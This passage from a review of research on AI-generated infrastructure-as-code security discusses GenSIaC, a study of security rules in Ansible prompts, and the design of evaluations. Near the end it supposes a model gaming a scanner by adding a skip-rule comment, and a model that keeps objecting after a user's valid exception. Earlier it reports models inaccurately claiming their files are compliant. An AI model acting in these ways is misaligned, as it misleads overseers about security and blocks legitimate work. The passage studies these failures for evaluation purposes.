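The researchers chose this approach partly because many weaknesses can't be fixed without information from the user. A warning comment is better than silent compliance if an engineer reads the file, but a pipeline that deploys the file automatically still deploys the password.

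Writing and reviewing also needed separate training. Training the model only on writing examples lowered its reviewing score to 0.138, less than half its score before any training. Training it only on reviewing examples raised its reviewing score to 0.850 but slightly lowered its writing score.

The test favours a model that learned from GLITCH. The researchers also used GLITCH to choose the test scripts, then removed its false alarms by hand, which left 148 scripts with 229 weaknesses. The manual check makes the answer key more accurate, but it can't add the weaknesses GLITCH missed. GPT-4 and other models reported some kinds of weakness that GLITCH doesn't cover, such as loose file permissions, but those findings don't raise their F1 scores.

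Every script used for training and testing had at least one weakness. The scores therefore don't measure how the model would treat a clean script, and a model trained only on flawed scripts may tend to raise false objections.

The researchers also trained the model on scripts for two of the three tools and tested it on scripts for the third. It scored 0.712 on reviewing Puppet scripts without any Puppet examples, close to the 0.805 it scored with them. But training on Chef and Puppet raised its Ansible score only from 0.387 to 0.403. The researchers didn't test Terraform, so training on these scripts might improve a model's Terraform reviews a lot or only a little.

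#### Security rules in Ansible prompts

Companies can sometimes get safer files without retraining a model. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put the security rules in the prompt. They studied 278 Ansible roles (reusable packages of tasks) for the web server Apache Tomcat and the database MongoDB, some written by 16 AI models and others by people.

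The researchers first asked each model for a Tomcat role without mentioning security. All 16 roles contained security smells. None used Ansible Vault to protect passwords, and six left out file permissions.

When asked whether their code followed any standards, seven models named suitable ones, such as Ansible's best practices. Their average security score was slightly lower than that of the six models that named none (0.599 compared with 0.618, on a scale from 0 to 1). A model's statement that its file is compliant therefore needs checking as much as an engineer's statement that security has signed off.

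The researchers then added Ansible's best practices and the relevant benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) to the prompt. A CIS benchmark lists settings for a product, such as who may own a directory and who may read it. With this prompt, four of the 16 models produced compliant roles. The best reached 95–100% compliance, while the human-written roles reached 23–43%. The researchers think the other 12 models failed because they had difficulty following many instructions at once.

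The comparison with people is uneven, because the models received the benchmark's rules as part of the task and the human authors may never have tried to meet them. The researchers checked compliance after deployment, so their test, unlike a scan of the files, would have given a lower score to a file that looked right but failed to apply a setting. The models, which include Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, are no longer current, and newer ones may handle long lists of rules better.

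### Testing with other rules and with users who object

When researchers judge a model by the rules it learned from, a higher score can mean that the model has learned to protect systems or only to satisfy those rules. None of these three methods had a fully independent security test.

| Method | Where the model got the rules | How researchers measured security | Same rules in both? | Tested with users who dismissed a finding? |
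|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraFormer | Verifier scores during training | Policy compliance scores | The same kind of rules | No such test reported |
| GenSIaC | Labels from GLITCH | Scripts selected with GLITCH and corrected by hand | Largely | No |
| Ansible prompts | CIS benchmarks in the prompt, with no training | Compliance with CIS benchmarks after deployment | Yes | No |

Evaluating configurations with the same scanner rules that guided repair or training can be appropriate. If a company must comply with a CIS benchmark, a test of compliance with that benchmark measures what the company needs to know. Presenting the result as evidence of security in general is a problem.

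Researchers could train a model with Checkov and judge its files with Trivy to test for more than compliance with Checkov's rules. This would still miss weaknesses that neither scanner detects. For the orders database, they could also calculate whether an outsider can reach port 5432, which depends on the network and not on how a rule describes it.

Researchers would also need to include users who object to a finding. They could adapt the routing-table experiment proposed in the section on reviews by having the user respond to the scanner's report with "Ignore that, the network is internal."

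The training methods could fail this test in opposite ways. GenSIaC's examples include a warning for every weakness that GLITCH reports, and none show a user with a valid reason for an exception. A model trained on them might therefore keep objecting even when the routing table confirms the user's claim. A model rewarded for clean reports might accept a claim that the table disproves, because adding a comment that tells the scanner to skip the rule could earn the same score as closing the port.
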